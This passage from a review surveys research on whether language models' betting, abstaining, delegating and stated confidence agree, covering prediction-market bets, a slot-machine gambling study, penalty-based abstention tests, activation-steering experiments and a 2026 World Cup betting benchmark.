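The main test used 366 questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events such as whether an AI company will reach a certain revenue. Pal and colleagues used the crowd's forecast as the price, so a model should have bet on "Yes" if its own probability was above that price and on "No" if it was below. No model chose the side that fitted its stated or measured belief more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models chose the side that didn't fit in most cases. When the models were supposed to follow the Kelly rule, most placed bets that were further, on average, from the amounts the rule prescribes than a bet of zero would have been.

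Reasonably adjusting to the crowd's forecast wouldn't explain why a model bets on the wrong side. Suppose it puts the chance of "Yes" at 70% and then sees a price of 0.45. If it gives the crowd some weight and moves to 55%, it should bet less, but still on "Yes".

Random variation doesn't explain them well either. The models' choices of side had a correlation of around 90% between the version for average winnings and the version for growth, so something fairly stable other than the belief measured must have determined which side they bet on. The example prompt that Pal and colleagues published illustrates the Kelly rule only with a bet on "Yes", which could have pushed some models toward that side.

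These results are about belief and do not show whether the bets or the stated probabilities were closer to the truth. Pal and colleagues used the 366 questions only to test consistency, and measured accuracy on 127 separate questions with known outcomes.

### Searching for an answer and standing by one

In the second experiment, the models answered 400 trivia questions and could use a search tool. They were told in the prompt that the tool was reliably correct and that they should use it only if they were unsure. Pal and colleagues sorted each model's answers into ten groups by confidence and checked whether it searched less as confidence rose, so they didn't have to assume a correct level of doubt at which to search. Their score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model searches less at every step up in confidence, 0 if there is no trend and −1 if the trend is fully reversed. Most scores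 were positive but well below 1. Mistral's stated confidence and Llama's token probabilities had almost no relation to when the models searched.

In the third experiment, researchers told models that their answers were wrong, whether or not this was true, and recorded which answers the models kept. A consistent model should give up its doubtful answers more readily than its confident ones. On the same scale from −1 to 1, GPT-4o mini averaged 0.88 and GPT-4o 0.84 over four sets of questions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.44. The GPT models had been among the least consistent bettors, so consistency doesn't seem to be a general trait. An overseer who finds that an agent defends its confident answers can't assume that it will also bet in line with its confidence.

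The scores also depended heavily on how Pal and colleagues measured belief. In one method they used token probabilities, and in another they asked the model the same question 100 times and counted how often it gave the same answer. On one set of factual questions, the same behaviour by Llama scored −0.89 (almost perfectly irrational) by the first method and 0.64 (fairly sensible) by the second.

Pal and colleagues accept that all of their measures may fail to capture a "true" belief that the model acts on, and that the model may not have a fixed one. Kumaran found that a model's stated confidence tracks its readiness to stand by its answer. This suggests that stated confidence would do well in the challenge experiment, but Pal and colleagues used only token probabilities and repeated answers there. Simple instructions helped somewhat. When the three smaller, openly available models had to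 add a percentage to their answers, their consistency rose by 0.19 measured by repeated answers, but by only 0.01 measured by token probabilities.

Across the experiments, the average correlation between a model's calibration and the consistency of its actions was only 0.17, compared with 0.51 between its performance on the task and consistency. Both averages are uncertain, because a rank correlation across seven models has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, and only one of the 16 correlations behind these averages does. The results are a good reason not to assume that a well-calibrated model will act consistently, but they are too weak to show that calibration and consistency are unrelated.

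The models were also old by the time Pal and colleagues revised their paper in February 2026. Three were small enough to run on a single computer, and the best were GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Current models may have quite different rates of inconsistency. But GPT-4o passed the coin-toss test perfectly and still bet against its stated beliefs most of the time, so better arithmetic alone may not make a model's bets match its stated beliefs.

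### Information that doesn't reach the action

A language model may have information that neither its statements nor its actions reflect, although people often treat actions as better evidence of belief because statements carry little risk. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tested for this gap with games in which a player has to work out something hidden, such as an opponent's habits or cards.

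In the simplest game, two players each chose A or B in every round, and a table showed the points for each combination. The opponent chose A with some fixed probability, which the model could estimate from earlier rounds. Sobotka and colleagues recorded the model's internal state, the numbers it computes just before it chooses, and trained a simple statistical program to predict the opponent's strategy from them. In four of five tasks across the different games, the program predicted the strategy more accurately than the models did when asked about it.

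The models made poor use of this information. A player who chose the best reply to the strategy read from the model's internal state would have earned more than the model in about 95% of games. That percentage doesn't measure the size of the loss, because even a small chance of choosing the worse option lowers a player's expected score. The loss was large for Llama 3.1 70B, which achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over random play. Replies based on its internal state would have recovered 96% of the points it missed.

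Part of the problem was that the models were biased towards the letter A. They often gave A a probability above 0.9 when it was the better choice, but they were much less reliable when B was better. A similar bias could affect bets, for instance if a model tends to pick the first side mentioned or a particular round number.

The statistical program may not have measured what the model believed. It learned from the correct answers, so it found the information in the model's internal state that best predicted them, which may not be what the model relied on. Sobotka and colleagues also tried to change the models' play by shifting their internal states towards a particular belief. In a poker game, shifting one model towards the belief that its opponent held a better card changed its play in the expected direction only about as often as would happen by chance.

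The models also had to answer with a single letter, so they could not reason in writing. For GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model, the gap largely disappeared in games with two choices but returned in games with three. The gap in that model seems to depend on how hard it is to work out the right action from a belief, and working out how much to bet is harder than choosing between A and B.

### Betting compared with skipping, delegating and hedging

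If a single underlying level of confidence determined a model's bets, refusals and requests for help, the model should bet low, refuse and ask for help on the same questions. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested this with 16 models and 5,000 questions in eight subjects. In one version of each question, the model bet 1 to 10 points on its answer and won or lost that amount. In other versions, it could skip the question for a small sure gain, choose between a harder and an easier question, or use tools and ask an expert. The last version only posed the question, and a program counted hedging phrases in the reply. Each version began in a new conversation.

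The five measures hardly agreed. For each of the eight models with enough data, Wang averaged the rank correlations between all ten pairs of measures. The averages ranged from −0.06 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.36 for DeepSeek R1 and were typically below 0.1. A low bet on a question was therefore a poor guide to whether the model would skip it or ask for help. One pair of measures could agree well even if the average is low, but the low averages make it unlikely that a single level of confidence underlies all five.

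The benchmark's best-known number, the "MIRROR gap" of 0.170, compares the share of questions models answered correctly when they had to bet with the share when they didn't. It shows that models gave more right answers when the prompt asked for a bet. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, went from 50% to 77%. Wang presents the gap as a sign that models are overconfident when they bet, but the formula doesn't include the size of the bets.

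The layout of the prompt explains some of this difference. Three models answered another set of questions in the same format, but gave a confidence rating from 1 to 10 instead of a bet. Their average accuracy was 57% with no special format, 61% with a rating and 71% with a bet. Betting might make models try harder, but the three percentages don't come from exactly the same questions. An audit of 50 results from this part of the benchmark also found that the software had misread five replies, which may happen more often with free text.

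Wang converted the bets into probabilities, treating a bet of 7 points out of 10 as 70%. The average Brier score was 0.315, worse than a model would get by always saying 50%. But at even odds, betting the maximum can be rational even on a weak belief, so the poor score is a reason not to read stakes as percentages. Larger stakes could still go with answers that are more likely to be right.

The wording of a question could also change the bets. Wang added phrases such as "Leading experts unanimously agree that" to some questions. Most models' signals of confidence changed little, but the bets of Llama 3.1 8B, the second smallest model, shifted by about 40% of the scale. The tone of web pages or messages that an agent reads while working could have a similar effect on its stakes.

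A further experiment tested whether models act on what they know about their own weaknesses. Each task combined two subjects, and the model could go ahead or pass its work to a tool or a person. In their weak subjects, models went ahead and got the answer wrong 60% of the time. Including their accurate past scores in the prompt made almost no difference. Telling them to act on those scores lowered the rate to 51%, and a separate system that made the decision for them lowered it to 14%. Much of that last drop follows from how the rate is defined, because a model can't fail at a task it isn't allowed to attempt. The system also took away work unnecessarily, as 39% of what it took away would have caused no such failure.

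### Bets on a slot machine

A slot machine is a useful test because every spin has the same chance of winning, so a change in the size of the bet can't reflect better information. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, gave six models $100 and a machine that paid three times the stake on 30% of spins. On average the player loses ten cents of every dollar bet, so the best choice is not to play. In some games each bet had to be $10, and in others the model could choose the amount.

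Models went bankrupt much more often when they chose their own bets (5% to 72%) than when the bets were fixed (0% to 3%). Lee and colleagues also found that when models chose their bets, the share of their remaining money that they bet rose by an average of 58% after a loss and 28% after a win, although the odds never changed.

Those two percentages overstate how strongly the models reacted. The share rises after a loss even if the bet stays the same, because there is less money left. With fixed $10 bets, this alone produced a rise of 10%. Lee and colleagues also counted every fall as zero, so rises and falls that should cancel out average to an increase. For example, suppose a player with $100 ignores the results and tosses a coin before every spin to choose between betting $10 and $20. By the same method, this player's share would rise by 40% after a first loss and 17% after a first win.

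There is better evidence that losses influenced the bets. Llama 3.1 8B played one version of the game in which it chose a stake of up to $70 at the start and had to keep it, and another in which it could change the stake before every spin. It went bankrupt in 5% of games in the first version and 85% in the second. It usually stopped after its first loss when the stake was fixed, but played about 16 rounds when it could change the stake. For five of the six models, responses also mentioned winning back losses more often when the model could choose its bets freely.

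The instructions also mattered. In a related game with several losing investments, models told to set themselves a target went bankrupt in about 36% of games, compared with 19% otherwise. They often raised the target during play. If an overseer sees different stakes from two agents, or from one agent before and after a prompt edit, the difference may come from the instructions.

Lee and colleagues examined the internal states of two of the models to find what drives their bets. They could partly predict how aggressively a model would bet from one pattern in its internal state, but strengthening that pattern didn't change the bets. They found a different pattern by comparing unusually bold rounds with unusually cautious ones, and adding it raised the bets while removing it lowered them. Information about risk therefore seems to be at least partly separate from control over the stake in these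 models. This fits the finding by Sobotka and colleagues that useful information in a model's internal state may have little effect on its choices.

### Why the experiments disagree

Some of the disagreement disappears once we see that the researchers compared the bets with different things.

| Experiment | What the model bet on | Odds | Results shown between bets | What the bets were compared with |
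|---|---|---|---|---|
| Todasco | Other models' answers | Always even | After each round | Whether the bet was right |
| Pal and colleagues | Future events | Different for each question | None | The model's own probability |
| Wang | Its own answers | Always even | None in the main test | Its other behaviour on the same questions |
| Lee and colleagues | A slot machine | The same on every spin | After each spin | Earlier wins and losses |

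A model could do well in the first experiment and badly in the second, because a bet can be right even when it contradicts the model's stated confidence. None of the four experiments tested whether stakes add information to a stated probability. Testing this would require recording the stake, the stated probability and the outcome for each answer, with the odds and the bankroll held constant.

The tasks also differed in how easily a model could tell good bets from bad ones. The answers in Todasco's pilot came from models with accuracies between 22% and 97%, so many of the good bets were easy to identify. On Metaculus, the price already reflected the opinions of at least 100 forecasters, and a model that disagreed only slightly with them could easily end up on the wrong side. On the slot machine, skill could not make a large bet safer than a small one.

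Models may appear inconsistent because they bet on whichever outcome they think is more likely, regardless of the odds. Suppose a model thinks an event has a 70% chance and the price of "Yes" is 0.90. It should bet on "No", because "Yes" is overpriced. A model that simply bets on what it expects to happen would choose "Yes" and count as inconsistent. A model with this habit would make the mistake on a large share of questions if its probabilities were less extreme than the crowd's. The coin-toss check couldn't reveal the habit, since neither side of a fair coin is more likely. Todasco's pilot couldn't either, because at even odds the more likely outcome is always the better bet. One could test this possible explanation by counting separately the questions on which the model and the crowd agree about which outcome is more likely.

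Feedback on an agent's wins and losses can make its stakes more informative, less informative or no different, depending on whether past results predict future ones and whether the model uses them. Todasco's forecasters saw 25 results for each of the same six models after every round and learned which models to bet against. In the slot machine experiment, past results contained no information about the next spin, but bets still seem to have changed in response to them. In a separate test, Wang found that accurate feedback about a subject hardly changed most models' bets on related questions.

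It probably also matters whose answer the model is betting on. A forecaster that bets on another model's sum can try the sum itself and consider that the other model is small, and the two will often make different mistakes. When a model bets on its own answer, the faulty memory or reasoning that produced a wrong answer may also make a large bet look safe. Todasco's result is therefore better evidence for having one model bet on another's work than for trusting an agent that bets heavily on its own.

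## Answering, abstaining and handing over

An agent that may decline a question places a bet of fixed size whenever it answers. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses L points and declining earns nothing. An agent with confidence c then expects to earn

c − (1 − c)L

points by answering. That is at least zero when c(1 + L) is at least L, so the agent should answer only if

c ≥ L ÷ (1 + L)

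An agent that answers is betting L points, the penalty for a wrong answer, to win one. The bet breaks even when the agent's probability of being right is L/(1 + L). This threshold is about 0.09 for a penalty of 0.1, 0.50 for a penalty of 1, 0.91 for 10 and 0.99 for 100.

One decision shows only whether the agent's confidence is above or below the threshold, but an overseer could narrow the range by repeating the question with different penalties for a wrong answer. If the agent answers when the penalty is 5 and declines when it is 10, its confidence should lie between 0.83 and 0.91. This works even if the agent cares only about its average score and would stake everything or nothing if it could choose the amount. It works only if the agent takes the penalty into account.

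### Penalties that hardly change behaviour

Wang and colleagues tested whether models do so. Their test, RiskEval, used questions from Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school maths). They ran it on ten models from 2025, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. Each prompt gave the scoring rule, with a penalty between 0.1 and 100, and asked for either an answer with a numerical confidence or the word "ABSTAIN".

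The share of questions the models declined stayed almost flat as the penalty rose a thousandfold. Their stated confidence also hardly moved, which is correct because a penalty doesn't change the chance that an answer is right. But the models didn't use that confidence to decide whether to answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, they made the choice their stated confidence justified between 12% and 62% of the time.

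The model at 62% was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was consistent because it was overconfident. Its stated confidence averaged 85%, with an expected calibration error of 0.73, so answering nearly everything often fit its stated confidence.

Wang and colleagues then replaced the models' decisions with an outside rule, which kept an answer only if the model's stated confidence was at least L/(1 + L). To compare scores across penalties, they divided each score by 1 + L. On this scale, a model that answers every question scores its accuracy minus the threshold, and a model that declines them all scores zero. With a penalty of 10, a model that always answers and is right 40% of the time scores 0.40 − 0.91 = −0.51.

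On Humanity's Last Exam at the higher penalties, the rule raised all ten models' scores. DeepSeek V3.2 in its reasoning mode went from −0.61 to −0.03, and GPT-4.1 mini from −0.85 to −0.17. But all ten still scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question. The gain shows that the models should have answered far fewer questions, but it is weak evidence that their stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. On GPQA Diamond at the same penalties, the rule raised only three models above zero, all to less than 0.01.

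The rule made one model, GPT-5 nano, slightly worse. It got roughly 96% of the school maths questions right but stated an average confidence of 81%, so the rule made it decline many questions it would have answered correctly. Its willingness to answer was a better guide to whether it was right than its stated confidence. An overseer who wants to use the rule should first adjust the stated confidence using past results, which Wang and colleagues did not do.

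### Evidence that confidence causes abstention

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It reports an experiment in four phases, mainly with GPT-4o:

1. The model answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The researchers recorded the token probability of its answer and, separately, its stated confidence.
2. It saw the same questions with a fifth option, to decline. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option, though all of them did, and added that it is "better to be safe than sorry".
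3. The researchers changed the internal state of a different model, Gemma 3 27B, while it chose between answering and declining.
4. The prompt told the model to decline if its confidence was below a given percentage, which the researchers varied from 0 to 100.

In the second phase, GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions. Its token probabilities from the first phase predicted which questions it would decline much better than the questions' difficulty, their wording or how easily a search could find relevant facts. It was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77%. The change around that point was gradual, and an increase of ten percentage points in confidence lowered the chance of declining by about 12 points.

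So abstention followed confidence, but it improved accuracy only slightly. GPT-4o got 63.7% right in the first phase, when it had to answer everything, and 69.1% right on the questions it later chose to answer. With perfect knowledge of its own mistakes, it could have answered just as many questions and got them all right. If its answers would have been the same as in the first phase, about 60% of those it withheld were correct.

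The third phase used activation steering to test cause and effect. The researchers took 25 questions that Gemma had answered correctly with a large gap between the probability of its answer and the probability of declining, and 25 with a small gap. They averaged Gemma's internal states in each group and subtracted the small-gap average from the large-gap average. Adding this difference to Gemma's internal state on new questions should make the model more confident, and subtracting the difference should make it less confident.

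Gemma declined to answer 28.2% of the new questions when its confidence was left unchanged. It declined 66.5% when the researchers lowered its confidence the most, and 7.0% when they raised it the most. Between the lowest and highest settings, the number of questions it answered almost tripled, but its accuracy on them fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%.

One weakness is that the researchers chose the two groups partly by the probability of declining, so the direction they found may represent the choice to decline as well as confidence in the answer. That would make the result less surprising. They attribute about two-thirds of the effect to a shift in probability from declining to the real options, which is hard to separate from the choice itself.

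### How both results can be right

RiskEval tests whether a model changes its confidence threshold for answering when the penalty for a wrong answer rises, while the four-phase experiment tests whether confidence determines which questions the model declines, whatever its threshold. A model that declined whenever its confidence was below 20%, regardless of the penalty, would fail the first test and pass the second.

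RiskEval also leaves the model to work out that, with a penalty of 10, it should answer only if it is at least 91% confident. The fourth phase gives the model the percentage. GPT-4o declined more often as the percentage rose, but followed it only loosely. When its confidence was 80% and it was told to answer if more than 46% sure, it declined about half the time.

How often a model abstains depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. RiskEval's main prompt asks for the model's "best answer", which encourages it to answer, but the second-phase prompt urges caution. In a later experiment by Kumaran, removing similar cautious sentences cut GPT-4o's abstentions on factual questions from 72% to 35%. The fourth-phase prompt written for GPT-4o had so little effect on Gemma that the researchers generated 20 paraphrases and used one under which Gemma declined every question at a threshold of 100%.

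Cautious wording can't explain everything, though. Wang and colleagues also tried a prompt that told models to decline if they weren't confident enough, without saying how confident that was, and it changed almost nothing. The choice of models could matter too, since the four-phase study left out Llama 3.1 70B for declining only 4% of the questions. One could test how much the missing calculation matters by giving the same models the same questions, with a penalty of 10 in one prompt and a threshold of 91% in another.

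An overseer can't infer much from how often an agent abstains. An agent that declines half its questions may just have a more cautious prompt than one that declines none. The questions an agent declines under a single prompt are more informative, because they tend to be the ones it was less confident about.

### How a model forms its stated confidence

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model works out its confidence only when asked for it, or assesses its answer while writing it and retrieves that assessment later. A language model's internal state at each token depends only on the text up to that token, so any information about confidence present just after the answer must have formed before the request for a rating.

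The experiments mainly used Gemma 3 27B and trivia questions. When the researchers steered the model's state at the line break after its answer, the confidence it later stated changed. Steering one token further on had no effect. Steering at the last token before the rating also changed the stated confidence, but in later layers of the network, as expected if the information travels from the line break to the rating.

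A swap experiment tested whether the line break held confidence and not just the content of the answer. The researchers replaced the internal state after an answer the model had rated high with the state after one it had rated low. The model's stated confidence in the high-rated answer fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. Swapping in the state from another high-rated answer did not cause this drop.

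Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model assesses its answer automatically and stores the result. When they scrambled the answer and then restored the model's state at the line break, only part of the stated confidence returned, so other routes may also contribute. The stored assessment also explained much of the variation in stated confidence that the token probabilities didn't, which they interpret as evidence of a richer evaluation of the answer. The additional information could help an overseer if it is about correctness, but it might be about something else.

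### Standing by an answer

Kumaran later tested what this additional information is about. The design borrows from the experiments in which rats wait longer for a reward when they are more likely to be right, but Kumaran measured confidence separately from the action. A model first answered a question and rated its confidence, with no mention of the choice that would follow. In a new prompt, it then saw the question and its answer, and chose between giving the answer to a fictitious user and replying "I don't know".

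An overseer could use that choice as a signal. Kumaran's published abstention rates can be used to calculate how often the models' answers were right, both when they gave them and when they withheld them. The same rates give an AUROC for the choice, which is 0.5 plus half the difference between the abstention rates for wrong and right answers. The table covers the four models that answered without written reasoning, on a multiple-choice version of the factual test SimpleQA and on MMLU-Pro. For stated confidence, it uses the ratings the models gave in ten verbal classes.

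| Model and test | Committed | Right when committed | Right when withheld | AUROC of choice | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, SimpleQA | 32% | 64% | 49% | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SimpleQA | 85% | 59% | 53% | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 28% | 80% | 57% | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Qwen 3 235B, SimpleQA | 91% | 66% | 49% | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
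| Gemma 3 27B, MMLU-Pro | 17% | 38% | 27% | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 4 31B, MMLU-Pro | 94% | 52% | 19% | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | 27% | 46% | 26% | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3 235B, MMLU-Pro | 69% | 51% | 25% | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.71 |

In every row, the models were right more often when they committed than when they didn't. But the choice to commit was no better than stated confidence at ranking right answers above wrong ones, and was usually a little worse. Token probabilities ranked the answers better than either in every row. The comparison puts the choice to commit at a disadvantage, because a yes-or-no signal can't rank answers within each group. Even so, these figures don't support the idea that a model's actions are a better guide to whether it is right than what it says.

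Kumaran's main comparison uses stated confidence to predict whether the answer is right and whether the model will later commit to it. For Gemma 4 on SimpleQA, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.53 for correctness and 0.80 for commitment, while the AUROCs for token probabilities were about 0.66 and 0.64. Across the eight rows, the median gap between the two AUROCs was 0.13 for verbal classes and 0.02 for token probabilities. For percentages it was 0.20, leaving out Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro, which rated nearly every answer 100. The contrast isn't perfect, because token probabilities also showed a gap of at least 0.10 for GPT-4o and Gemma 3 on SimpleQA.

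Stated confidence can predict commitment better than it predicts correctness even when it contains nothing unrelated to the truth. Suppose an agent gives half its answers 90% confidence and the other half 60%, and is right at exactly those rates. If it commits to the 90% answers and withholds the rest, its confidence predicts commitment perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.70. The gap is 0.30, although the agent is perfectly calibrated and acts consistently on its confidence. It appears because the agent's confidence fully determines whether it commits to an answer, but gives only the probability that the answer is right.

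Kumaran therefore looked at the part of stated confidence that token probabilities can't predict. Suppose two answers have the same token probability, but the model rates one "highly likely" and the other "almost certain". If the higher rating reflects additional evidence, the second answer should be right more often. If the difference is random noise, it should predict neither correctness nor whether the model commits to its answer.

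The part of stated confidence that token probabilities could not predict still predicted commitment, with a median AUROC of 0.64 for the verbal classes. For correctness its median was 0.49, no better than chance, and in several cases answers that scored higher on it were right less often. Kumaran also removed from token probabilities the part that stated confidence could predict. The remainder still predicted both correctness (0.69) and commitment (0.63).

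So the extra information that Kumaran and colleagues found in stated confidence seems to reflect mostly the model's readiness to stand by its answer. A model's stated confidence and its decision to commit may both come from something only loosely related to whether the answer is correct. If so, an overseer who sees an agent state 95% confidence and then commit to the answer should not treat the commitment as separate evidence that the answer is right. An overseer who already has the token probabilities learns little more about correctness from the stated confidence, at least for these models.

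The result depends on token probabilities being a good measure of the model's evidence. They were for the four models in the table, but less so for four reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. A reasoning model has usually settled on an answer by the time it gives one, so the token probabilities are close to 1 whether the answer is right or wrong. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probabilities did in four of the seven comparisons available. Stated confidence still predicted commitment better than it predicted correctness in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test, but it is harder to tell for these models whether the difference has anything to do with evidence.

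Kumaran also found signs of the later choice in Gemma 4's internal state just after it answered, before it received any prompt about committing. A simple statistical program used that state to predict the choice with an AUROC of 0.94 and correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. A difference in this direction is expected because the model computes its choice from the same question and answer, while correctness depends on facts it may not have learned.

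The steering test gives stronger evidence. Kumaran took the direction in Gemma 4's internal state that separates high from low stated confidence, and removed the part it shared with token probabilities. Steering the model towards low confidence along the remaining direction made it withhold more answers. The internal states came from the first step, when the model could not decline to answer, so this experiment avoids the weakness in the earlier steering study.

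### Handing questions to a teammate

An agent that can pass a question to someone else needs a different threshold for answering. If a teammate is right 70% of the time whatever the question, and the aim is to get as many right answers as possible, the agent should keep only the questions on which its own chance is above 70%. An agent that would get half the questions right, and knew which half, could keep those and hand over the rest for a team score of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 85%. Without that knowledge, it could do no better than hand over every question and score 70%.

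*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) describes an experiment called the Delegate Game. Models first answered every science and general knowledge question alone. In the game, each prompt included a made-up record of a teammate's right and wrong answers to similar questions, and the model could answer the next question or delegate it to the teammate. Models were never asked to rate their confidence, so they couldn't do well by imitating how people talk about being unsure.

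A model could still base its choices on how hard a question looks, so Ackerman measured the link between a model's choices and its earlier results after accounting for topic, length and other visible features, including people's difficulty ratings for the science questions. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the strongest link was 0.3. When Ackerman replaced the earlier results with the uncertainty in the model's token probabilities, the link reached nearly 0.5 for one model. Newer models generally did better, though the newest in the study dates from August 2025.

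The models' choices were often linked at least as strongly to visible signs of difficulty as to their own results. Ackerman reports that models relied on these signs less in the Delegate Game than in alternative designs, but still relied on them. Some signs were misleading. Several models were more likely to hand over questions that asked for a number, although they had done better than average on those. Nearly 30% of the visible features that significantly predicted delegation were associated with questions the models were more likely to get right.

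Most models delegated more to a better teammate. But some, particularly OpenAI's, were reluctant to hand over any question, even to a teammate with a perfect record, much as other models failed to use a reliable search tool when unsure. Ackerman suspects that training gave the reluctant models a habit of answering. Such a model keeps most questions, so keeping one is only a weak sign of confidence. Handing one over may be a stronger sign of doubt because it is rare.

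Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model whose team scored higher than either member would have alone. The gain was 5.4 percentage points on one set of science questions and 8.6 on one set of factual questions. In most other cases, the team did substantially worse than its better member.

### Difficulty that all models share

A question can be hard for every model or hard for one in particular. An overseer deciding which answers to check can use information about either kind of difficulty. But an overseer choosing between agents needs to know which is better at this question, and comparing their confidence helps only if each agent's confidence reflects its own abilities.

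*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) tested 20 models on six sets of questions covering general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. Before attempting a question, each model said yes or no to whether it could answer it, usually with some additional context removed. On the factual questions, the models largely agreed on which ones were difficult and differed mainly in how difficult a question had to be before they said no.

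This shared sense of difficulty was only partly accurate. On the general-knowledge questions, it correlated at 0.59 with how difficult the questions proved for the models as a group. The correlation fell to 0.23 after Moran and Whiting removed the questions on which nearly all the models agreed or nearly all had the same result. The models' confidence was therefore less helpful on the remaining questions, where an overseer would need it most.

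One test of self-knowledge compared models in pairs. If Claude predicts that it can answer a question and Gemini predicts that it can't, Claude should do better on that question. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average agreement between differences in confidence and differences in results was 0.037 for general knowledge and 0.025 for one set of mathematics problems. Even this small agreement disappeared when the two models had similar overall accuracy, which suggests that it came from one model being better in general.

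The other set of mathematics problems was an exception. When asked whether they could solve a problem, reasoning models often tried to solve it first and then reported how it had gone. Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge, because they wanted to know whether a model can judge its ability without using it. The distinction matters for theories of metacognition but hardly matters to an overseer. An agent that tries a problem before saying how sure it is gives the overseer a more useful answer, although this takes more computation.

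Moran and Whiting also asked one or two models per set of questions for the same judgment 20 times, and used the share of yes answers as a confidence score. They compared this with the share of all the models that answered yes when asked once. The group's judgment predicted the model's success better than the model's own judgment in six of seven cases and nearly tied in the other. For Claude 3 Haiku on general knowledge, the AUROC was 0.75 with the group's judgment and 0.62 with its own. Averaging over different models cancels more errors than asking one model repeatedly, so part of this advantage would remain even if each model had some information about itself.

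Given these findings, some of what looks like self-knowledge in the Delegate Game could reflect which questions are hard for models in general. Ackerman accounted for a question's visible features, but not for how difficult other models found it. On the other hand, Moran and Whiting measured confidence with a single yes or no, so they might have missed self-knowledge that a finer scale would pick up.

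The models' written reasoning contained information that their yes-or-no judgments left out. Moran and Whiting trained a simple statistical program to predict success from features of the question and of the model's reasoning about whether it could answer, such as the reasoning's length and how often words like "maybe" and "wait" appeared. On three of the six sets of questions, the program predicted success better than the model's own repeated judgments did. For GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro, the program's AUROC was 0.71 and the model's was 0.63. The program had the advantage of learning from questions with known results, but an overseer who keeps records could train one in the same way.

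## Agents that bet and trade in markets

Betting markets give an overseer a very good record of an agent's stakes, because the price is public, the agent decides how much to risk, and the result eventually shows who was right. Researchers and companies have let agents bet on football, trade contracts on future events and speculate in cryptocurrencies, sometimes with real money.

### The 2026 World Cup

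In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four agents bet on all 104 matches of the tournament. About a day before each match, an agent searched the web, estimated the probability of each side winning and of a draw, and could bet up to $100 of virtual money on one outcome. For example, one agent gave Brazil a 55% chance of beating Norway and bet $40 on Brazil, but Norway won 2–1. The agents couldn't have memorised any results because the matches hadn't happened yet.

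All four agents named the same most likely outcome in 92% of matches, but their bets varied much more than their forecasts. Their probabilities followed the bookmakers' odds almost exactly, and none had a better Brier score than the bookmakers.

| Bettor | Top pick right | Bets | Average stake | Bets won | Return on money staked | Correlation of stake with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
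| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66% | 73 | $21 | 33% | −18.1% | −0.20 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 68% | 55 | $27 | 51% | +8.0% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 103 | $84 | 63% | +3.7% | 0.54 |
| Grok (Expert Mode) | 68% | 104 | $61 | 67% | +10.3% | 0.85 |
| $100 on the bookmakers' favourite every time | 68% | 104 | $100 | 68% | +10.0% | none |

An overseer can't compare these amounts between agents, because a $50 bet would have been small for Gemini and very large for Claude. Gemini's habit of betting close to the maximum may have been rational, since it got a fresh $100 for every match. AI World describes similar differences between models in a 2025 cryptocurrency contest, where Qwen took the largest positions and reported the highest confidence.

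Grok's stakes followed its confidence more closely than any other agent's did, with a correlation of 0.85. Ding and colleagues don't define confidence precisely, but it is probably the probability the agent gave to the outcome it bet on. A straight-line formula based on confidence would account for 72% of the variation in Grok's stakes, so an overseer could learn most of what the bets show from those probabilities alone.

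Claude's negative correlation isn't necessarily a fault. A sound bettor could produce it too, because a stake should depend on the edge, the gap between the bettor's probability and the price, rather than on the probability alone. Suppose a bettor gives an outsider a 30% chance at a price of 0.20, and a favourite in another match a 70% chance at a price of 0.68. The Kelly rule puts 12.5% of the bankroll on the outsider, which will probably lose, and 6.25% on the favourite, which will probably win.

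Claude seems to have bet roughly this way. It bet against the bookmakers' favourite 58% of the time, and tended to stake more on these unlikely outcomes, which it considered underpriced. As a result, it won only a third of its bets, although the outcomes it rated most likely happened two-thirds of the time. Its percentages were a much better guide to what would happen than its bets were.

The strategy makes money only if the outcomes are underpriced, and Claude's bets against the favourite lost 24%. An agent can expect losses like this if its probabilities are the right prices plus some random error, because the outcomes that look most underpriced to it are then the ones it overrates most. The agents' probabilities were close to the bookmakers' but slightly less accurate, so Claude probably overrated many of the outcomes it thought were underpriced. Claude may also have been unlucky. Someone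 who places 73 equal bets at fair odds of 2 to 1 will lose 18% or more about one time in seven.

Luck probably helped Grok, because it nearly always backed the favourite and favourites won more often than their prices implied. Those priced at around 62%, for example, won 78% of the time. Betting a flat $100 on every favourite would have made $1,041, or 10.0% of the money staked, so Grok gained almost nothing by varying its stakes. In a tournament with more upsets, Claude might have looked like the better bettor. Ding and colleagues write that betting against the market was unprofitable for every agent, but their results show a 33% gain on Grok's five bets of this type, which are too few to support either view.

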